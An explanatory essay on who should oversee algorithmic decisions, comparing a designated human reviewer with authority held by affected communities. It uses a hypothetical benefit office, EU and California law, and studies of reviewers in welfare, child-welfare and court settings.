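# Community governance of AI and the human in the loop: who should oversee algorithmic decisions

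## Who decides what when an algorithm is used on people

Government agencies and companies use algorithms to help decide who receives a welfare payment, who gets a loan or a job interview, and whom an inspector visits. The algorithms make mistakes that affect people who had no part in choosing the software. Laws and company policies commonly assign a person to check the results. Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, mandate human oversight of high-risk systems (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026). Supporters of community governance of AI instead want the affected community to hold power over the system itself. The affected community is the people whose lives the system's decisions change, as distinct from those who build, buy or operate it.

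The two camps often have different decisions in mind, which makes their disagreement look larger and simpler than it is. So it helps to separate the decisions first.

### Four decisions in one benefit office

A hypothetical city receives 10,000 benefit applications a year. A tool scores each application for fraud risk and flags 1,000 of them. The city holds payment on the flagged applications, and one caseworker reviews each flag and then pays or refuses. The other 9,000 applicants get their money without this check.

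A council or an agency head chose to adopt the scoring tool. The city could instead have checked a random sample of applications or rewritten a form that applicants kept misreading.

Someone also set the tool's target and its threshold. The target is what the tool predicts. Application forms don't record fraud, so the developers train the tool on old files and have to decide whether to count as fraud only the cases where an investigator proved deliberate deceit, or every overpayment, including those caused by an honest mistake or the agency's own error. These two choices could produce tools that flag quite different people, and the city could describe either tool to the public as fraud detection. The threshold is the score above which the tool flags an application. If the city lowered it until the tool flagged 2,000 applications, the office would probably catch some fraud that it now misses,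 but the caseworker would have twice as many applications to review and more honest applicants would have to wait for money.

The caseworker then decides each case. Paying an applicant whom the tool flagged is an override, meaning a reviewer's decision to depart from the algorithm's output.

Somebody also has to be able to stop the tool after it has done harm, so somebody has to judge how much harm justifies stopping it, and on whose evidence.

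The caseworker's ruling on one application is a case decision, a decision about one person. Adopting the tool, setting its target and threshold, and stopping it are system decisions, because they concern the tool itself and so reach everyone it scores. Power over cases does not add up to power over the system. Suppose the tool gives high scores to people whose monthly income jumps around, and a shop worker with irregular shifts gets a flag. The caseworker reads her payslips and pays her. The next week brings another shift worker, and then another. After forty overrides the caseworker has put forty cases right, and the tool goes on flagging shift workers exactly as before, unless someone with authority over the target or the threshold hears about the pattern and acts on it. (A city could give the caseworker herself the power to suspend the tool. Nothing rules that out, but it would be a separate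 grant of power.)

Hospitals also separate case decisions from system decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who makes a case decision by overriding an AI output they judge to be wrong and changing that patient's report. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many such errors. System decisions are made by a radiology governance committee, which can limit the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead, who can suspend its use.

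### In, on and over the loop

A human in the loop must approve, or can change, an algorithm's output before it takes effect. The caseworker is in the loop for flagged applications. She is also the designated reviewer, the single official or employee whose job is to check the outputs. A human on the loop watches a system act by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. A human over the loop sets the system's goals and reviews its totals without seeing each case.

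Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use this three-part vocabulary and describe how each arrangement typically fails. Approving every decision is the strongest and slowest control, and under a heavy caseload it turns into rubber-stamping, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. People who monitor become less vigilant over time, and people who read totals find out late about harm to individuals. Darapaneni et al. recommend layering the arrangements according to what is at stake and reserving case-by-case approval for high-value decisions or vulnerable groups.

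A small rule change can remove the need for a person to take part in a decision. Suppose the refusal letter goes out automatically ten days after a flag unless the caseworker cancels it. She has the same power to override as before, but if she falls ill, applicants receive refusals that nobody has read, whereas under the original rule payments would wait for her. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on this difference. A person is in the loop only if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default but the person can prevent or alter the result. Under these definitions, the ten-day rule puts the caseworker on the loop, though in the looser everyday sense she is still in it, since she can change the output before it takes effect.

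The answer also depends on which decisions count as part of the process. The caseworker in the original example is a gate for refusals of flagged applicants, but she is neither gate nor switch for the 9,000 unflagged payments, because she never sees them. When a city says it has "a human in the loop", that may be true for only a tenth of its applications.

Baum and Laux treat what other writers call "over the loop" as two further forms of being on the loop. In one, a person periodically reviews past decisions and adjusts the system for the future. In the other, a person sets limits in advance and revises them after seeing how the system behaves. Both work on the process and cannot change the result for an applicant whose letter went out last week, so in the benefit office they are ways of making system decisions.

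Usage outside these works is loose. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has a separate term, "human-in-command", for someone who can oversee a system's whole activity, including its social and legal effects, and decide when or whether to use it, which covers both adopting and stopping the tool. The Commission also says that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. In Singapore, the *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), guidance from the national data-protection regulator (PDPC), ties "human-over-the-loop" to a supervisory role, which sounds closer to what others mean by "on the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) dismisses a typical definition of "human in the loop", which asks only for human input "at some level", as too vague to mean much in practice. That complaint seems fair for this definition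 but is less persuasive against the gate-and-switch version, which at least gives a test that one can apply to a real office.

These terms describe a person's position in relation to a machine, but not whom that person answers to. In the invented city, the caseworker, a colleague watching a dashboard and a department head reading quarterly totals would all work for the city.

### Being asked and deciding

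The standard tool for thinking about the power of people outside an organisation comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, where she had been chief adviser on citizen participation. Officials in these programmes talked constantly about participation, but she thought their use of the word obscured whether residents could change anything. She wrote that participation "is a categorical term for citizen power". She ranked eight kinds of participation as rungs on a ladder, grouped into three bands, by how far citizens determine the outcome. The last column of the table applies her rungs to the invented benefit office.

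| Rung | Band | What residents get | In the benefit office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support | The city seats claimants on a panel and uses their names to promote the tool |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Treatment for their supposed failings | The city sends flagged claimants to a class on honesty in form-filling |
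| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information, with no channel for a reply | A leaflet explains the score |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A survey or hearing, with no assurance that it will count | The city asks claimants what they think of the tool |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Seats from which to advise | Two claimants join a board, and the agency keeps the decision |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | Claimants and agency must agree on the threshold |
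| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of seats, or a veto | A claimants' board can suspend the tool |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full charge of policy and management | A claimants' organisation runs the fraud checks |

For algorithms, the most important division on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation is between rungs 5 and 6. Up to rung 5, someone other than the community makes the decision. Consultation in the plain sense, collecting people's views while someone else decides, includes both her fourth and fifth rungs. Community authority, the power of an affected community to approve, alter, suspend or reject a system, begins at rung 6.

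Arnstein drew examples from both sides of the break from New Haven, Connecticut. At a public meeting on the city's Model Cities proposal, members of the Hill Parents Association demanded to know why residents had played no part in drafting it. The officials running the meeting replied that the meeting was itself participation, and took a show of hands on each component, such as whether people favoured a health clinic. Residents of the Hill neighbourhood later formed their own corporation. The city gave it $110,000 of a $117,000 federal planning grant to hire its own planners, and it held eleven of the twenty-one seats on the board reviewing its plan.

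The number of seats a group holds does not always show how much power it has. In Philadelphia, the residents' organisation had only five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, but no plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated an end to their differences. Arnstein describes this as a veto.

Consultation can still improve a decision. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education, because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two groups agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions. The residents' knowledge of their own lives changed the plan, although the planners could have ignored it.

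Arnstein called her typology deliberately provocative and acknowledged its weaknesses. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the "have-nots", her word for people shut out of political and economic decisions, form a single bloc. She also listed arguments against community control, including that it costs more, splits up public services, lets local opportunists exploit their neighbours, and can hand people control without the money to succeed. She said nobody should take these arguments lightly. The ladder ranks arrangements by how much power citizens have, so a high rung doesn't show that the resulting decisions are good.

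By Arnstein's criteria, no Model City reached citizen control, the top rung of her ladder, because federal law gave city councils the final veto over Model Cities plans. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the council represents the neighbourhood. Arnstein reports Daniel P. Moynihan's argument that city councils do represent the community, and counters it with Adam Walinsky's description of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a Brooklyn district of 450,000 people that had only one high school and needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress in 1968.

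*Participatory AI?* (Young, 2025) traces three traditions behind today's "participatory AI", which differ in how much power they hand over. Community-based participatory research tries to move the decision to the people whom a project affects most. Participatory design began in the Scandinavian labour movements of the 1970s as a way to strengthen workers, but has since drifted towards improving products for their users, who get few chances to challenge the product's premise. Deliberative methods such as citizens' assemblies draw a representative sample of the general public, which may dilute the concerns of those with most at stake. In the invented city, these could mean a claimants' group choosing the target, a focus group testing the wording of the refusal letter, or a random panel of residents debating fraud detection in general, and an official could truthfully describe any of them as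 public participation in AI.

### The dispute

Critics of the designated reviewer argue that a single person brings their biases to every file, with no colleague placed to notice. They also argue that the reviewer lacks proximity to harm, which is first-hand experience of what a system's errors do to people. The caseworker, for example, has probably never missed a rent payment because of a wrong flag. The critics propose instead that many people from the affected communities should help to design such systems and have the right to interrupt them before harm spreads. Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this "shared authority" in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*.

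Defenders of the designated reviewer think the right safeguard for an individual applicant is a trained, identifiable person who has the applicant's file and the power to override the algorithm. Advocates of community authority think the people living under a system should be able to approve, change, suspend or reject it. Advocates of institutional oversight want a public body that answers to voters or the law to review whether and how an agency may use a system.

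A city could combine parts of these positions. It could keep the caseworker, give claimants a veto over the threshold and still need a regulator's permission to buy the tool. The positions conflict when claimants want to stop a tool that the regulator has approved, or keep one that the regulator has rejected.

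## The case for a designated human reviewer

Defenders of the caseworker in the invented benefit office argue first that she can get information the scoring tool doesn't have. The payslips that cleared the shop worker with irregular shifts weren't among the tool's inputs, so no change to its settings could have accounted for them.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give a medical example. Software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that the hospital can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. That is usually reasonable, but it fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions and for a clinic that has no blood. A doctor who knows either fact can correct the estimate. (The three law professors argue neither for nor against human review, and they disagree with each other about how useful people are.)

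The second argument is that some cases call for professional judgment. Sentencing guidelines leave out some mitigating factors, so judges sometimes depart from them, and some people think only a human can decide what is fair when a general rule fits a case badly. But as Crootof and colleagues point out, a reviewer who treats every case as special gives up one of the main benefits of a rule, the consistent treatment of similar cases.

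A single reviewer can also keep up with the caseload. The caseworker in the hypothetical city gets about twenty flags a week and can settle each one on the day she opens it. If a claimants' board had to rule on every flag at a monthly meeting, more than eighty applicants would be waiting for money by the time it met.

Finally, an employer can train one person for the task and check whether the training worked. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guide *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends using a method from airport security for other kinds of review. At airports, software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns immediately whether they caught each one. A benefit office could do much the same by slipping old files with known answers into the caseworker's queue.

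### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand human review of some automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

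The article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. *Humanwashing* argues that most uses of AI will fall outside it because a human plays some part in them, and that people may then learn very little about how an organisation reached its decision. On this reading, an agency could weaken an applicant's rights by appointing a reviewer. EDPS offers no legal interpretation, but its guide is stricter, treating a process as in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The guide says organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that this is the case.

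The AI Act places duties on organisations that apply whether or not anyone complains. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system, and providers must enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

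Under Article 14(5), a deployer using remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, but they think the Act makes the wrong party responsible for addressing it. The duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls only on the provider. The bias occurs in the deployer's organisation, and its causes include motivation and how the organisation is run. A provider can add a warning to a caseworker's screen but can't halve her workload. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that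 a reviewer trusted the system too much, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which is unknown for many decisions.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions on public benefits and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

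California's new law on dismissals is narrower but defines the reviewer's task more exactly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), presented his bill as the first of its kind in the United States and as a way to prevent abuses by requiring human oversight. *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), in the National Law Review, describes the procedure for an employer that relies "primarily" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A human must corroborate the output, using either the information behind it or other material such as personnel records and witness interviews. The employer can't use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete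 or misleading. The employee gets written notice that the employer relied on the system and that a human corroborated the result, and can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

As the National Law Review describes this rule, the reviewer may work from the same information that the system used. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the protection when it describes a duty on the reviewer to bring their own evidence. If a faulty door sensor recorded a worker as absent on six mornings, a reviewer could corroborate the output by counting six absences in the sensor log. A reviewer who interviewed the worker's colleagues would probably find the mistake.

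The Act is also narrower than the bill of the same name that was vetoed in 2025. The earlier bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, protected contractors as well as employees, and in most cases required employers to give notice before using a system.

### Nine roles and the conditions for useful review

These laws require a person but do not always make that person's purpose clear. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person can fill several at once. They directly discuss the need for override power in the error correction, justification and accountability roles. The other entries in the last column follow from their descriptions of the roles.

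| Role | What the person is there to do | Does the role need the power to override? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit a general rule to an unusual case, or counter bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Yes, and the power to stop the system |
| Justificatory | Give the affected person reasons | No, but the reviewer must understand how the system reached its result |
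| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than a data record | Disputed |
| Accountability | Be responsible for the result | Yes, if holding them responsible is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | No |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Only the power to withhold approval |
| Warm body | Keep a human in the job | No |
| Interface | Enter information and explain results to users | No |

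The dispute about dignity is over whether having a human present is enough. On the strong view, using a machine to make a serious decision about someone is disrespectful in itself, and a human decision-maker removes or reduces the disrespect. On the weaker view, which Crootof and colleagues find more acceptable, the human has to do something useful, such as hearing the applicant's side.

People can defend a human reviewer for one reason while wanting one for another. Professionals who fear for their jobs, for example, have an obvious reason to say that they catch errors. They may well catch them, but better software would be another way to reduce errors, and nobody will consider it if the aim of protecting jobs stays hidden. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins. They want lawmakers to name the role, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person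 is succeeding at it.

The rest of the defenders' case depends mostly on the corrective role, which a reviewer can fill only under certain conditions. Crootof and colleagues write that a person may legitimately bear responsibility for a final decision if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. The EDPS guide adopts four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out in 2024. The system must give the reviewer a means to intervene, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, real freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning they actually try to protect the people affected. The guide adds sufficient time, training that includes examples of the system's failures, expertise in the subject, and decent working conditions.

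A designated reviewer can meet several of these conditions on paper and none in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, managers set targets that favoured the number of notices over their accuracy. Many employees passed notices without a proper review, although in theory they had the power and understanding to stop them.

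An explanation from the system does not always satisfy the information condition, because a plausible explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In a 2021 experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some with the help of machine recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse treatments. Evidence that the reviewer can check is more useful, and the designers of a recent court study built their software around this idea.

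### Evidence that reviewers catch errors

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a crude comparison between decisions made with and without a human reviewer. Its MiDAS software flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No human took part. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had been involved. After a class-action lawsuit, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

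For every hundred people accused, cases with human review had about fifty fewer false accusations than fully automated ones, but forty-four people were still falsely accused. Nobody randomly assigned cases to human review or full automation, so the reviewed cases may have been easier or better documented to begin with. The figures make full automation look terrible, but the false accusations that remained under human review should also make its defenders uncomfortable.

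Two older studies examined child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each report of suspected abuse or neglect a risk score. Hotline workers saw the score and decided whether to send an investigator. For a time, without the workers knowing, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs and display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Presumably they noticed that the score didn't fit the caller's account and the county's records.

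*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analyzes four years of screening decisions in the same county and reports interviews with workers. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, but with workers deciding, the disparity was 9%. The workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's weaknesses. The 20% figure is hypothetical, since the county never let the tool decide alone, and the results on accuracy were less clear-cut. Workers could also have reduced the disparity while getting some individual cases wrong. Still, the two Allegheny studies rule out the simplest complaint about reviewers, that they just follow the tool's recommendation.

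The best recent experiment concerns debt collection. When a creditor sues and the defendant doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, which may lead to deductions from the defendant's wages. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court is often the only check on defects in the creditor's papers. Staff there handle up to 30,000 requests a year and spend an estimated four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct before getting a judgment.

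The team then built an assistant on a large language model. It checks a file, about 55 pages on average, against seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued within the four-year time limit. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" to the reviewer, who makes the decision. It also shows the quotes or tables the recommendation is based on, with a link to the original page.

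Sixty-six law students took part in the trial. The team gave them 80 minutes of training, which a court attorney had helped design, then randomly divided them into two groups in separate rooms, one with the assistant and one without. Each student reviewed twelve cases, with up to ten minutes for each. For each case, the team took as correct the majority answer from three students who had read the file independently beforehand.

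Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time and aided students about 94%. Aided students were also about a quarter faster. They did especially well on requirements that meant searching many pages for a fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors on the balance of the debt when the original lender wrote it off. Much of the overall improvement came from fewer mistaken objections. When unaided students rejected a case over the debtor's address, they were right only 34% of the time, compared with 57% for aided students.

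Whether a reviewer is worth having depends more on how the aided students compare with the assistant alone. The assistant was right about 93% of the time, and the students who used and checked it were about one percentage point more accurate. Worledge and colleagues didn't show that this difference was statistically significant.

That one point conceals many changes in both directions. Across the 1,428 decisions in the aided group, the published accuracy rates imply that the assistant made roughly 100 wrong recommendations. The students caught most of them, according to Worledge and colleagues. In some cases they followed bad advice on a question that unaided students got right, though there were few such cases for any one requirement. But the aided students still made roughly 90 errors. If they caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, dozens of those errors must have been cases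 where the assistant was right and the student was wrong. The time limit may explain a few, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied when time ran out. Reviewers who are independent enough to correct a machine will also sometimes override it when it is right, so an assessment that counts only the mistakes they catch will overstate their performance.

### The rubber-stamp charge

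Critics say that the reviewer mostly shields the agency from blame, because the agency can cite the reviewer's approval and keep using the algorithm unchanged. The legal scholar Ben Green, quoted in *Humanwashing*, argues that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then escape accountability for the harm.

Defenders of human review reply that this describes badly designed review. A Polish adviser whose manager forbids overrides will agree with the algorithm, and so would anyone else in her position. She would behave differently if she had authority, time and evidence that she could check. Crootof and colleagues similarly argue that lawmakers often notice something algorithms do badly, add a human who is supposed to do it well, and assume that the strengths of both will combine. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and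 "machines are better at". They propose regulating the whole arrangement, including the software, the staff and the organisation, as American regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

The court study gives the reply some support. In a random sample of more than ninety requests, the Los Angeles court rejected none, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment. The unaided students rejected such requests in eight of eleven reviews. They were beginners, but they had an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes, while court staff have no standard checklist and average about four. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and students who know researchers are watching may look harder. Still, the students did better with less experience and easier working conditions, which suggests that court staff let bad cases through because of the conditions they work under.

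High rates of agreement are weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than critics often claim. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS treats the figure as a reason to question whether the officers were judging for themselves, but it could also reflect justified trust. Suppose that 50 of the invented city's 1,000 fraud flags are wrong, and that two caseworkers each agree with the tool 950 times. The first overrides exactly the 50 wrong flags. The second overrides 50 flags at random, so she will probably catch only two or three of the wrong ones, refuse payment to more than forty honest applicants and pay more than forty people who were committing fraud. Because their agreement rates are identical, the city needs files with known answers to tell them apart, like the planted threats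 in airport X-rays.

Defenders who blame a failed review on bad design have to say beforehand what good design consists of, then accept the result when an agency provides it. Otherwise no result could count against them. The court study comes close to such a test. Its reviewers caught most of the errors, but on average they added little to the software's performance. The study also lasted only a few hours, and Worledge and colleagues warn that reliance on the assistant could grow over weeks or months of use. They are planning a year-long study with the court.

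Other evidence suggests that good conditions for the individual reviewer may not be enough. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. *Humanwashing* also cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks and where the AI alone was better than the person alone. If that pattern holds, improving the software could make the reviewer's corrections less valuable and eventually harmful. The Los Angeles assistant beat unaided students on all seven requirements, so under that pattern, adding a student should have made the results worse. Instead, students with the assistant matched or slightly beat it on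 six of the seven. Being able to check the highlighted passage in the original file may have made the difference, but the experiment didn't test this because no group used the assistant without citations.

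## The case for authority held by affected communities

Studies of human review usually measure how well the reviewer decides. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that this research centres on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person affected by the decision. A caseworker may judge well even though the applicant has no way to question what the office measures. Supporters of community authority want applicants to have the power to question it, which better training or a lighter workload for the caseworker would not give them.

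### The Theory of Interrogative Reasoning

Styles, Williams, Teran and Johnson make this complaint about the human in the loop in an essay published in June 2026. Meme Styles, the founder and president of the community-led evaluation organisation Measure, coined the name "Theory of Interrogative Reasoning" for a practice in which communities keep questioning a system before its harms become normal. She writes that over a decade of work on education, health care and public safety, she saw the people most affected recognise problems first, while institutions dismissed their warnings as anecdotal, emotional or premature until the harm was widespread.

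She starts from three questions. Who is close enough to a harm to recognise it early and describe it clearly? Whom do institutions believe when someone presents evidence of harm? And when do the people close to the harm join the process, with enough access to shape, pause or redirect the system? Styles and colleagues derive five principles from these questions:

1. Proximity: the people closest to a harm can identify it first, and their closeness is a form of expertise.
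2. Several humans in the loop: one decision-maker, especially one far from the setting where the harm occurs, can't adequately question its consequences.
3. Continuous questioning: correcting a bias once doesn't remove it, because it changes as systems grow and incentives shift.
4. Belief: a warning leads to change only if the institution believes the people who give it.
5. Timing: a correct warning achieves little if it comes too late or the institution is slow to respond.

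Jose Teran turns these principles into steps for a software team. Before training a model, the team would write down who benefits from it, who bears more than their share of the risk, and what else could count as success. The answers affect which data the model uses, how the team labels past cases and how it measures performance. In the invented benefit office, someone decides at this stage whether "fraud" includes honest mistakes.

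During development, the team would test scenarios with the communities closest to potential harm and collect early warnings from them. It would release the system in stages, with compulsory rounds of questioning between stages. The organisation would also set trigger thresholds based on statistical anomalies and harm that the community reports. These thresholds are separate from the score at which the benefit office's tool flags an application. Warnings would follow a defined route that can lead to a pause or a change of direction. Teran considers questioning symbolic if it can't alter a system's incentives.

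He also wants community representatives to share with engineers, product managers and subject experts the power to define valid evidence. Otherwise, an agency could agree to a trigger threshold and then classify every complaint as an anecdote.

Zameshia Williams criticises the reviewer, whom she calls "a single institutional actor". In her example, a generative AI system summarises a humanitarian crisis and portrays the people affected as passive victims. The reviewer may lack the cultural closeness to notice the problem or the mandate to challenge it. The description then goes into the project's problem statement, which is biased before anyone collects data.

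An employer can grant a reviewer a missing mandate, as defenders of the designated reviewer recommend, but it can't as easily supply closeness to the harm. Adding three caseworkers who had never claimed a benefit would put several humans in the loop without bringing the office any closer to the harm, so the demand for several reviewers makes sense only together with the demand for proximity. Measure has tried parts of the approach at public meetings in Austin, Texas, and is testing it with thirteen community organisations, but Williams still calls it unproven.

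### The argument in six premises

Styles and colleagues don't set out a formal argument. A reconstruction needs six premises:

1. People who live with a system's errors recognise some harms earlier and more clearly than the people who build, buy or supervise it.
2. A designated reviewer usually lacks this experience and can't make up for it by working harder.
3. Institutions often disbelieve affected people, or respond too late, when those people have no power to make them act.
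4. Harm is easier to prevent before an institution has fixed a system's purpose and put it into wide use.
5. Systems and their surroundings keep changing, so a single early review will miss things.
6. People who bear the risks of a system are entitled to a share in decisions about it.

The conclusion is that affected communities should hold continuing power to question, pause and redirect a system, beginning before anyone builds it.

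Premises 1 to 5 support a claim about results, that shared power would reduce harm. Premise 6 concerns legitimacy and is mostly implicit in the essay. Sylvester Johnson comes closest to stating it when he writes that proximity to harm should confer "standing, not suspicion", but "standing" could mean a witness's credibility or a participant's right to decide.

Without premise 3, the case about results supports only a duty to ask people early and often. Suppose the city had to publish every claimant's warning and answer it within thirty days. If that made the city fix the tool, the claimants' knowledge would have led to the fix even though they held no power. Supporters can reply that an official who has to answer can still refuse forty times in a row. That seems right for an agency that puts volume before accuracy, as in Robodebt, but it is less convincing for one that wants to find its own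 mistakes.

### Knowing more and having a right to decide

The claim that affected people know more and the claim that they have a right to decide are easy to confuse because both are about the same people, but either can be true without the other.

A witness to a road accident may know more about it than anyone else in the courtroom, but this doesn't entitle her to give the verdict. Similarly, a claimant may know exactly which question on the form everyone misreads, and the city may badly need to hear it, but this doesn't give her any right to set the fraud threshold.

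A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it. Claimants flagged by a fraud-detection tool could likewise be entitled to a say over it, even if a random audit finds its errors sooner than they do. The comparison is limited, because the patient decides about her own body, while a claimants' board that stops the tool also decides for other claimants and for the taxpayers who pay for undetected fraud.

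The two claims can also put different people on the board. A welfare adviser who has never claimed a benefit but helps three hundred flagged applicants a year may see more of the tool's errors than any single applicant. She deserves a seat if seats go to those who know most, but if they go to those who bear the risk, an applicant who has never thought about the tool has a claim and she does not. Authority based on knowledge should also cover only the questions people know about. Claimants may know what a six-week wait does to a tenant but not how much fraud a higher threshold would let through. If their authority came from bearing the risk, they would have the right to set that threshold too, even if they chose badly.

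Both kinds of complaint arose over SCOPE, a biometric system that the World Food Programme used to distribute food in Uganda's Bidi Bidi refugee settlement. Ragnet (2024), in *The Democratic Deficit in AI Humanitarian Systems*, reports that SCOPE had difficulty capturing the fingerprints of elderly people and of people whose hands were worn from manual labour, and that some refugees went without food as a result. She thinks consultation might have revealed this earlier. Many refugees also felt they had to surrender their biometric data to eat. A better scanner would solve the fingerprint problem but would not resolve this complaint.

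A right to govern an AI system could rest on contributing data to it as well as on bearing its risks. *Position* (2025), which argues for a "right to AI", treats data as something society produces together and should therefore own and manage collectively. On that view, a past applicant whose file helped train the fraud tool could claim a share in governing it even if it never flags her.

### Situated knowledge

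Styles and colleagues cite the feminist theorist Donna Haraway when they call proximity a form of expertise. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Haraway attacked the idea of an observer who sees everything from nowhere, which she called the "god trick". She argued that everyone sees from a particular position and through particular instruments, and that objectivity requires people to acknowledge this and answer for what they claim to see. The caseworker, for example, sees an applicant through a file that someone else designed, and an agency hides this when it presents her as a neutral check.

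Haraway thought there was good reason to trust the views of subordinated people because they have a decent chance of seeing through the god trick. But she gave closeness less authority than the essay does. She warned against romanticising the less powerful and wrote that their standpoints need critical examination too. She thought that seeing from below takes at least as much skill as the most advanced scientific imaging, and that belonging to a group isn't enough to acquire that skill. She also rejected relativism, the idea that all positions are equally good. A claimant can be close to the harm and still be wrong about its cause, for example if she blames the tool for a delay that the post office caused.

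Haraway's account favours several people's views over one person's. "Situated knowledges are about communities, not about isolated individuals," she wrote, because people see more by combining and criticising partial views. This supports including claimants in discussions of the tool, but it doesn't settle who should have a vote.

### Design justice

*#TravelingWhileTrans, Design Justice, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (Costanza-Chock, 2020) describes an airport body scanner whose operator must select "male" or "female" for each traveller. The software compares the traveller's body with a statistical norm for the selected sex and highlights any large difference. Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, triggers an alert around the chest if the operator selects "male" and around the groin if the selection is "female". An officer then carries out a physical search.

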